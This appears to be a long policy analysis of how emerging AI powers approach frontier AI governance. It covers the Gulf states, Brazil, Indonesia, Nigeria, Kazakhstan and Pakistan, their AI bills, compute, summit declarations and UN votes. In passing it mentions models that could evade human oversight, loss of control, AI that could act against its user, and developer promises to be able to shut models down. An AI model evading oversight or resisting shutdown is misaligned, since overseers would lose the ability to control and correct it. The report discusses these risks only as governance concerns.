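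One worry is that developers will use Gulf money and electricity to escape limits set elsewhere. This would work better against rules that the United States did not support, such as a European limit on training, than against American ones. Humain and xAI, for example, are planning a Saudi site to train future versions of xAI's Grok model (TechAfrica News, 2025). Because xAI is an American company, Washington could still regulate it there and stop its supply of chips.

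A Gulf state might also become a hold-out itself. The UAE's agencies now have an exemption with no expiry date that lets them import chips, and those chips would keep working for years if relations with Washington worsened. Building a new site would probably take much longer than Finke's four months, which would give other countries some warning. They would have far less warning if the UAE switched an existing data centre from serving customers to training a model.

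Because the Gulf states depend on American chips, they would for now be a poor refuge from any agreement the United States was determined to enforce. An early sign of how Washington intends to use this leverage will come in April 2027, when G42's exemption expires. The Commerce Department could make renewal conditional on reporting large training runs for any customer, or it could simply ask for more investment.

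## The plans of Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and other developing countries

Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria together have more than 700 million people, but their governments have far less money than the Gulf states and fewer AI researchers than India. They rely more on loans, foreign companies and models that others trained. The three countries differ a good deal, especially in how much funding and legislation support their plans.

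### Brazil

Brazil's science ministry presented a national AI plan in July 2024 and published the final text in June 2025. The government put the cost at R$23 billion (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, more than three times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

| Area | Planned, R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 | 25% |
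| Public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Training and skills | 1.15 | 5% |
| Projects with immediate impact | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | 0.4% |

More than half of the total is loans, so the headline figure is partly a guess about how much Brazilian firms will want to borrow. It is also hard to tell from public reporting how much of the money is new and how much the national science fund would have lent anyway. The small budget for regulation includes a proposed centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, the closest thing in the plan to a body that could evaluate models.

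The ministry has set aside about R$1.8 billion for a supercomputer that it wants to be among the world's five most powerful. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy roughly 10,000 H100s, which would need nine or ten months to perform 10^26 operations. Researchers in many fields would share the machine, so nobody is likely to have all of it for that long. For now, the main public system is Santos Dumont, at a national laboratory in Petrópolis. It has a few hundred advanced chips, some of which the state-controlled oil company Petrobras paid for in 2025.

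In December 2025, TikTok announced a data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará costing more than R$200 billion, almost nine times the budget of Brazil's national plan. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so a large cluster of advanced American chips there would probably need a licence under the US rule of November 2026. Brazil is a founding member of China's new AI organisation, WAICO (Silva, 2026, *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*), but US officials will still decide which American chips it gets.

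Brazil's best-known domestic models come from Maritaca AI, a company with roots at the University of Campinas. It built an early version of its Sabiá models by training Meta's open-weight Llama further on Portuguese text. This was cheap, and several other countries have since done the same.

### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill on 10 December 2024, after a deal between the parties and almost 200 proposed amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). It sent the text to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A Chamber committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate before a vote (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação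 da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, congressional leaders put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

Brazil's AI bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies in early November. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) notes that it would make AI developers pay rights holders, which gives news publishers reason to support it and AI companies reason to resist. If the deputies change the text, the Senate has to consider it again.

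Under the Senate's version, the developer of a general-purpose model would have to estimate the model's risks, including any "systemic" risk. Before selling the model, a developer that found such a risk would also have to document its tests for foreseeable harm, record the dangers it could not remove and publish a summary of its training data. Nobody outside the company would have to test the model. The Senate set no threshold for computing power, so whether these extra duties applied would depend largely on the developer's own assessment, at least until a regulator disagreed.

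The bill defines systemic risk as a significant impact on fundamental rights. A judge could read that to include mass deaths, but the senators did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. The bill does require reporting of serious incidents, including threats to life and interruptions to critical infrastructure. According to Vilela, it also bans systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. But it exempts systems built only for national defence, so the ban would not apply to the armed forces, the most likely users.

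Research, development and testing before a model reaches the market are also exempt. A company could therefore train a model of any size in Brazil and keep it for internal use without falling under the law. The bill is a reasonable basis for joining an agreement on incident reports and perhaps on testing, but Brazil would need new legislation to limit training.

A violation could cost a company R$50 million (about $9 million) or 2% of its Brazilian revenue. A frontier developer could easily afford that, so the regulator's power to suspend a system would matter more. Some deputies want stronger consumer protections, and a separate bill that passed the Chamber's science committee in June would require audits for discrimination and human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

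Brazilian politicians are willing to regulate foreign technology firms over American objections, so fear of American companies does not explain the delay. In early December the Chamber approved special competition rules that could apply to five large American companies, including Amazon and Meta (The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026)), although Washington calls the rules a trade barrier (Ribeiro's *House to vote on Big Tech rules that Washington calls a trade* (2026)). The Senate will decide on them next. Brazilian politicians have so far regulated such firms over competition, elections and copyright, and have given severe AI risks much less attention.

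### Indonesia

Indonesia has backed its AI plans with less money and legislation than Brazil has. Its first AI strategy, which a state technology agency published in 2020, runs to 2045 and prioritizes health, public administration, education, food and cities. In August 2025 the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs released a draft roadmap and draft ethics guidelines for public comment. The roadmap proposes a sovereign AI fund for 2027 to 2029, probably under Danantara, the state investment fund. The draft gave no amount for the fund, so most of the roadmap had no identified source of funding.

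Officials planned to turn the drafts into two presidential regulations, first in 2025 and then in early 2026. Their status since then is poorly documented. Even if President Prabowo Subianto signs both, they would mainly coordinate ministries, because under Indonesian law only a statute or a regional regulation can create criminal penalties. A 2023 ministerial circular on AI ethics contains only advisory principles for organisations, such as safety, transparency and privacy. It sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and does not require anyone to test a model.

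Private companies own most of Indonesia's computing power. Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in the country over four years, and the telecoms company Indosat has built AI data centres with Nvidia's chips. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was going to use. By the measure in the new US rule, those chips would score more than 80 million points, about seven times the threshold. If the arrangement is still running, the supplier will need an American licence by mid-February 2027. Indonesia has no comparable rule about who may rent large clusters on its territory.

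Indosat and the ride-hailing and payments company GoTo also produced Sahabat-AI, a family of open-weight models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. The first versions, in 2024, had 8 and 9 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter version followed in 2025. The developers started from American open-weight models, including Llama.

Indonesia has shown that it can act against a foreign developer without an AI law. In January 2026 it became the first country to block Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia did the same a day later. Indonesia restored access about three weeks after its block, once X, the social network that carries Grok, had promised new safeguards. The government relied on existing internet rules and the size of the Indonesian market. This is good evidence for the optimists'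 claim that large markets have influence, but the harm was visible to anyone with an account. A hidden ability to help with a biological weapon would not have prompted the same response, because nobody in Indonesia has the job of looking for one.

Regional policy helps explain Indonesia's preference for voluntary rules. The 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) leaves companies to assess their own risks and lets each country adapt the advice. A 2025 supplement on generative AI recommends testing and incident reporting but does not require them. Indonesia can therefore follow ASEAN policy without passing a law. Members can still adopt stricter rules, as Vietnam did when it passed a binding AI law in December 2025.

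In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders also agreed to create a regional AI safety network. Indonesia could use it to share evaluators and test results with its neighbours, which would be cheaper than building its own institute. It is not yet clear how many staff the network will have or who will pay them.

### Nigeria

Nigeria's communications ministry gathered about 120 experts in April 2024 to write a national AI strategy, and published a draft that August. The strategy covers infrastructure, skills, the use of AI in the economy, ethics and governance. The ministry announced $3.5 million in seed funding from companies and other partners, less than a thousandth of Brazil's planned total. The strategy is better treated as a list of aims, because there is no sign of a public budget large enough for its data centres and research programmes.

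Computing power is scarce across Africa. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, puts the continent's share of global data-centre capacity at about 1% and says that most African capacity is used to run models rather than train them. Nigerian operators also face an unreliable electricity grid.

Nigeria has still produced a domestic model, the open-source N-ATLAS. The Nigerian company Awarri built it with the government and released it in September 2025 for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) cites it as an example of a resource that other developing countries could adapt. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 400 million tokens. One pass through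 that data takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could do in roughly 14 hours. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow a training run 50,000 times larger.

| Country | Model | Largest version | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Sahabat-AI | 70 billion parameters | Llama and other open-weight models |
| Nigeria | N-ATLAS | 8 billion | Llama |
| Kazakhstan | KazLLM | 70 billion | Llama |

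A ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would harm these projects more than a limit on training would. Indonesia and Nigeria could keep the models they have already adapted but would have no newer ones to build on.

Nigeria's draft digital economy bill is much more ambitious than its budget. Besides the risk assessments and accredited auditors that Schwab and colleagues describe, the bill would require providers of high-risk systems to report on their impact every year. Press accounts in early 2026 put the maximum penalty at ₦10 million (about $7,000) or 2% of a provider's revenue in Nigeria. The government hoped to pass the bill in early 2026, but it was still a draft at the end of July.

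The bill applies in principle to foreign providers, and Nigeria has fined a foreign technology company before. Its competition commission fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its treatment of users and their data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025 even though Meta had warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram. An AI developer with few paying customers in Nigeria could leave more easily than Meta. Regulators would also need staff who can judge the quality of an auditor's report on a frontier model, and the strategy has no budget for hiring them.

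Nigeria's strategy mostly deals with bias, privacy, job losses and the misuse of data. The African Union takes a similar approach. In its Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, it asks members to write national strategies and build skills and infrastructure while managing the risks. The AU strategy is not binding and came with no money, but it gave Nigeria, Kenya and others a common outline, which may make their laws easier to align later. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed the idea of a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, but so far they do not seem to have raised anything close to that amount.

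### Other governments

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect two months later. Like the EU's AI Act, it bans practices such as social scoring and manipulating people without their knowledge, but it contains little about general-purpose models. Kazakhstan also has a ministry for AI and a state supercomputer with around 500 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than thirty times the number that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Its university researchers trained KazLLM on about 150 billion tokens, which took at most around 6 × 10^22 operations, well under the treaty's limit on training. Kazakhstan has about 20 million people and a middling budget, but it has got further than Indonesia in both law and public computing.

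Malaysia mainly wants to host data centres. Foreign companies have planned several gigawatts of them in the southern state of Johor, next to Singapore. In July 2025, under American pressure over chips that might be reaching China, Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or trans-shipping American AI chips. This is useful practice for a safety agreement because customs officers are learning to track the relevant goods. But Malaysia adopted the rule to protect its access to chips, and would have less reason to enforce limits that threatened its investors' business.

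Kenya has very little computing power, but it takes part in international testing and has a detailed bill in committee. European donors helped to pay for its 2025 AI strategy, and Kenya's influence depends partly on such support continuing.

South Africa argued during its 2025 presidency of the G20 that developing countries should help write AI rules. Its cabinet later approved a draft AI policy that would have created a national AI commission and an insurance fund for harm caused by AI. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft weeks later, in April 2026, because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) reports that the department had used generative AI to write the draft without checking the results. SAIIA thinks much of the policy was sound, and argues that African and BRICS countries can gain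 real control only by pooling their infrastructure.

Türkiye has asked for the strongest international rules. Jahangir and Hendrix report that in September 2026 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called for a UN convention on AI and said a common legal framework was long overdue. Türkiye's own AI strategy, for 2021 to 2025, was mostly about jobs, research and economic growth, and a 2024 opposition bill to regulate AI made little progress. Erdoğan risks little by supporting a convention whose terms nobody has written. His speech is evidence that Türkiye wants a seat at the negotiations, but it is much weaker evidence that the country would accept inspectors.

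At the other extreme, Argentina's President Javier Milei promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively, and offered companies tax incentives and limited liability for their AI agents. This makes Argentina a possible host for developers seeking lenient rules, although, like Brazil and Indonesia, it would depend on American chips.

### The fear of exclusion

Governments that want investment will usually accept safety rules as long as the data centres still get built. It is harder to address the objection that the leading countries will use safety as a reason to keep everyone else behind. Nigeria and Pakistan each raised part of this concern, in different terms, at the United Nations in September 2026.

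Nigeria objected to fear of AI in its statement to the General Assembly, which Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered for President Bola Tinubu. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Shettima said, according to the text in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026). He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's, and blamed much of the anxiety on distrust between people. He did not accuse anyone of using safety rules to hold Nigeria back. Kashifu Inuwa, the head of the country's IT agency, came closer to doing so in New York when he urged leaders to make sure that AI does not deepen existing inequalities, according to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026).

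Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that efforts to slow frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace and restricted everyone else, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). Pakistan has its own AI ambitions to protect. Its 2025 AI policy aims to train a million people by 2030, and the government has offered surplus electricity to data centres and bitcoin miners, but it has yet to show that it can pay for most of this.

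Much of Dar's argument is right. If every country accepted a limit of 10^24 operations tomorrow, American companies would keep their advantage unless the agreement also made them give up the models they have already trained with hundreds of times as much computing power, and Pakistan would have promised never to catch up. The fear also looks reasonable because in 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models on security grounds, then restored access to Americans first.

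The usual reply is that severe harms would fall on these countries too, and perhaps hardest. An engineered pathogen, for example, would probably reach Lagos and Karachi long before a vaccine did. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had been vaccinated against COVID-19, but only about 9% of Africans had received a full course. Banks and power companies with small security teams would also be easier targets for AI-assisted attacks. The Oxford workshop paper says that more familiar harms, such as disinformation and biometric surveillance, also affect developing countries disproportionately and are poorly documented there.

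Both governments accept the premise of this reply. Dar said that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all". Later in the Nigerian statement, Shettima warned that no country can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders, and that cyberattacks exploit gaps between national responses. The comparison with a knife is also limited, because an attacker with a knife can hurt a few people while one with a pathogen could hurt millions, and because AI, unlike a knife, could act against its user.

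But the reply shows only that latecomers have a stake in safety, not that they should accept whatever rules the leaders write. Nigeria's position on climate change, in the same statement, suggests how a government can share a concern without accepting other countries' terms. Shettima said that Africa emits less than 4% of greenhouse gases and suffers disproportionately, so Nigeria is working towards net-zero emissions by 2060 and expects finance and technology in return. Applied to AI, that reasoning would support limits that bind the leaders first and payments to countries that give up the chance to follow them.

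Pakistan's record suggests that its support for restraint is more than a bargaining position, at least on military uses. In 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that states should prohibit AI applications without meaningful human control, and warned against a "technological monopoly" (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI*, 2025). In November 2026 its envoy insisted that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Geo News, *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026). Dar even wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He objected to a handful of companies or governments making those decisions, and a negotiator could address that objection by giving other states a real vote.

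Countries that depend on open-weight models would need more than a vote. If an agreement stopped developers from publishing powerful weights, Nigeria and Indonesia would need another way to build tools in their own languages. The members could guarantee them access to models running in American or Chinese data centres, with permission to adapt those models. That would keep dangerous weights out of circulation, but the supplier could switch the service off. After June 2026, few governments would accept a promise not to do so unless there was a penalty for breaking it.

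## The record of signatures, memberships and votes

Nigeria and Pakistan made their objections in speeches, which commit a government to almost nothing. Signing a declaration or joining an organisation commits it to a little more, because critics can quote the text back later. The table records the signatures, memberships and votes of thirteen emerging AI powers across eight instruments that governments have created since 2023. It uses the August 2026 membership of the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the membership of the American-led Pax Silica after its June 2026 summit, and the list France released at the time of the 2025 Paris summit.

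| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Call for Control, Sept 2026 | Paris, Nov 2026 | WAICO | Pax Silica | San Francisco, Nov 2026 | Testing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
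| Saudi Arabia | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qatar | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Bahrain | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Kazakhstan | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| South Africa | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Türkiye | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Malaysia | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |

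The table has no column for the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 because an endorsement reveals little about where a government stands on severe risk. About 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China.

Eight of the thirteen countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and six signed the Call for Control. Seven weeks after the Call, only Bahrain signed the more detailed Paris text. Only Kenya takes part in the testing network, which requires its members to contribute work.

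### What each text asks for

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. No later declaration on severe risk carries the signatures of all these countries.

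Around 60 governments and organisations, including China and India, signed the February 2025 Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The statement supports wider access to AI, competition, decent work and lower energy use, but says little about severe risks.

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. According to the text on the Finnish president's website, the signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also invite UN member states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. They want all this done without widening the gap between countries in access to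 AI's benefits, which meets part of Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries behind the Call, one more than the Finnish list, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

The second Paris text, from November 2026, goes well beyond information sharing. In the version on Government.nl, developers promise to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They also agree to support independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should settle who is accountable when large-scale damage crosses a border. Countries that import AI models would gain most from that provision, since their courts would struggle to reach an American or Chinese developer.

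The list of signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as of the day of signing, and the next day's Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch version also includes verification among the results that governments and companies urgently need. Neither list includes Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer.

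WAICO has a firmer legal basis than these declarations because its members signed an agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a decision-making council and a secretariat in Shanghai that carries out its decisions. WAICO's three priorities are building members' AI capacity, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists steering AI in a safe direction among WAICO's aims. But neither account mentions a duty to report incidents, test models or restrict anything, so a country can join without accepting any of the four levels of commitment.

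Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Its founding declaration of December 2025 is non-binding. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other governments signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the group is unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible results so far.

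Ten of its members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they committed to protecting sensitive technologies from theft and hostile acquisition, and to protecting infrastructure such as ports and energy networks from disruption. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. The declaration calls the technology it aims to protect "super intelligence", but the reported commitments concern who obtains it, not whether it is safe. China's state-run press treated the declaration as a hostile act, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an exclusive small circle.

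One Pax Silica project could still be useful for a safety agreement. The US State Department is funding a system in Panama to track shipments of chips and minerals through ports and customs. Bean notes that the planned second phase covers India and Indonesia, though Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica. A system that can track export-controlled chips to Indonesia could also supply data for an international register of compute, if the United States agreed to share it.

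### Members of both camps

Kazakhstan is the only country on both the Pax Silica and WAICO lists. It joined Pax Silica at the June summit, and three weeks later its AI minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. In September President Tokayev signed the Call for Control. Kazakhstan could do all this because neither group has so far asked its members for anything that the other forbids.

Countries may not be able to keep belonging to both camps. None of the ten governments behind the San Francisco Declaration belongs to WAICO, and Kazakhstan did not sign the declaration. A government that promises to keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors, as Washington defines them, would have trouble running joint research with Chinese laboratories. One declaration is weak evidence, but it suggests that countries can belong to both camps only while membership requires little of them.

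The UAE has sided more clearly with the United States. It belongs to Pax Silica, signed the San Francisco Declaration and has stayed out of WAICO, all consistent with its agreement to cut AI ties with China in return for chips. But it also signed the Call, whose signatories want to explore the kind of international oversight that the American delegation had rejected in New Delhi. The Emirati government could therefore disagree with Washington about safety while depending on American chips, at least in a text with no legal force.

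NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* notes that neither India nor Brazil was in the first group to join Pax Silica. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports that India joined later, during its own AI summit, where it was presenting itself as a voice for developing countries. Brazil instead became a founding member of WAICO.

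Specialists discussing the summer's meetings at a Brookings forum worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would push countries into two blocs. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that some participants dismissed WAICO as being for show, with no Western and few African members. They were wrong about Africa, since SESEC's list shows that ten of the 29 founders are African, as are 13 of the 37 members after a second round of signatures. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after the June cut-off. Both groups seem to attract governments mainly by offering access to technology.

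The Call drew support from both sides of this division better than any other recent text. Eight of its 20 countries belong to Pax Silica, and three belong to WAICO: Kazakhstan, which is in both, Kenya and South Africa. All three are emerging AI powers. Without them, the Call would have come almost entirely from American allies and partners, so the optimists are right that these countries can widen support for a safety text, although neither superpower joined.

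### How the summits moved from severe risk to development

The first two AI summits dealt mainly with severe risk. In a statement at Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They mentioned models that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Türkiye and the UAE joined the statement, but Brazil and China did not.

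The Paris summit in February 2025 shifted the focus to access, jobs and energy, and the New Delhi summit continued in that direction a year later. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of the Indian declaration that the Council circulated nine days before its adoption, has seven themes, including skills, science and economic growth. The theme closest to safety relies on industry-led voluntary measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short draft.

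Much of the change came from the hosts. France began planning an "action" summit on jobs, culture and public-interest AI in 2024, while Joe Biden was president and the US government still supported safety talks. Hosts also have a commercial reason to keep summits upbeat. IAPS reports that India used its summit to announce more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, as France had used the Paris summit to attract investment.

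The United States then limited what any widely signed text could contain. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation, and the American government refused to sign even that mild statement. The British government also refused, partly because it thought the text too weak on national security. American resistance constrained India in the same way a year later.

Companies had less influence on the texts than their resources might suggest. Sixteen of them accepted demanding commitments in Seoul, and several of the same firms agreed to much milder ones in New Delhi. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, which had all signed in Seoul, promised in Paris to be able to shut their models down. Companies seem to sign roughly what the host proposes, but this may not hold for all of them, since Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI signed in Seoul and did not sign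 the latest Paris text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the nuclear inspectorate at the New Delhi summit, but governments did not take up the idea in the declaration.

The two Paris texts show the trade-off between the number of signatories and the strength of a text unusually clearly, because France was the host both times. The February 2025 statement had around 60 signatories and contained little about severe risk. The November 2026 declaration covers loss of control, weapons and shutdown, and nine governments signed it. Barrett's treaty model predicts this pattern, in which texts with many signatories require little of them. But fear of AI also grew a great deal in the 21 months between the two texts, so the smaller group is probably not the only reason the second is stronger.

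The emerging AI powers do not appear to have caused the shift. Eight of the thirteen in the table accepted Britain's wording about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and most of those eight signed again in Seoul. They later signed texts about development proposed by France and India. This counts against the simplest pessimistic view, that including more of these countries weakens the agreed text. However, they may have signed the early declarations because nothing in them would affect their own plans.

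### The countries missing from the Call

India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Call. One of the five belongs to Pax Silica, two belong to WAICO and two belong to neither, so rivalry between the superpowers does not explain their absence. India and Brazil are also willing to sign joint statements with Western governments. During the same week at the UN, both co-signed a declaration on multilateralism with the EU, Canada, Australia and Kenya, according to Jahangir and Hendrix.

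The content of the Call is a more likely obstacle. Bletchley and Seoul committed governments to study risks and discuss thresholds, whereas the Call supports compulsory testing and a possible international body with a role in verification. India's preference for voluntary tests and Nigeria's speech at the UN that week make it seem plausible that at least these two deliberately refused to sign.

The absence of Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia is harder to interpret. It is unclear which leaders Finland and Norway approached, how much time they gave them, or whether any of the five asked for changes. A government may also leave a text unsigned because two ministries disagree about it. The Call remains open to new signatures, and a late signature from Brazil or Indonesia would be better evidence than their absence is now.

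### Votes at the United Nations

UN votes can be more revealing than signatures, because every member state receives the same text on the same day. But the General Assembly has settled most questions of AI governance by consensus, which means only that no government objected strongly enough to ask for a vote. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on building AI capacity this way. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also by consensus.

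The appointment of the panel's 40 members went to a vote in February 2026 because the United States asked for one. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and about 70 countries did not vote. The members serve as individual experts. The member from India is Balaraman Ravindran, of the guidelines committee.

Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention have produced the best series of recorded votes.

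| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |

The three weapons resolutions asked for a report, arranged consultations and urged negotiators to make progress, but would not have banned anything. India still voted against the first, along with Russia, Belarus and Mali, while Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE abstained. India argued that the subject belonged in existing talks in Geneva, where decisions need consensus and India can therefore block them. India switched to abstaining in 2024, and Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were still abstaining in 2025. The United States supported the first two resolutions but voted against the third.

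Most emerging AI powers supported these resolutions. The reluctant ones were mainly countries with large armed forces or growing arms industries, such as Türkiye, which exports armed drones to dozens of countries. This pattern is about the closest the record comes to direct evidence for the pessimists, since governments that had or wanted the capability were less willing to discuss restricting it. Pakistan is an exception, as it has armed drones but has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Alliances and local conflicts also affect these votes, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

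Support has fallen faster at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more specific blueprint in Seoul the next year, but China did not. India endorsed neither text. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Their withdrawal did more damage to the summits than anything the emerging AI powers did.

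### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies and researchers. Tanner and colleagues report that more than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The figures combine rich and poor countries, so they don't show how India or Kenya ranked the two. But they suggest that a focus on development is common among governments and not peculiar to the New Delhi summit.

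The scientific panel presented its first report at the same meeting and warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Some participants at the Brookings forum saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape global AI rules, while others found it too abstract to produce results. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth.

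Some governments that sign few safety texts are active in other UN bodies. Nigeria, Kazakhstan and Rwanda sit on the AI for Good Global Commission, along with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The UN's telecommunications agency launched the commission in July with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Nigeria's membership fits what its vice president said in September and gives it a regular channel to frontier developers outside any safety agreement.

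Pakistan gave its warning about gatekeeping at a Security Council briefing on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, where Altman also spoke. The Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every state, but each of its five permanent members can veto them. A briefing imposes no duties, so the meeting is evidence of little more than interest in the subject. However, the Paris declaration, which governments signed in November, lists the briefing among the efforts it builds on.

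### Signatures and conduct

A voluntary text is most useful as evidence when compared with what the signatory does at home. The legal survey by Schwab and colleagues allows a rough comparison for some of the countries in the table. Kenya, South Africa and the UAE signed the Call, which demands mandatory testing, but had few or no binding rules. Brazil, which had the most binding AI law of the emerging AI powers in the survey, did not sign.

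So signing the Call does not reliably predict domestic law, and if anything the two are inversely related in this small group. Governments without a frontier developer can demand tests of other countries' models without taking on any burden themselves. Kenya is a partial exception because it also does testing.

At least one signature probably led to action. G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were among the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and G42 did so within a year. The promise was specific and had a deadline, and outsiders could easily tell whether a company had kept it. Most of the government texts have none of these features. In the New Delhi draft, signatories mainly "take note" of voluntary initiatives, which does not commit them to any action.

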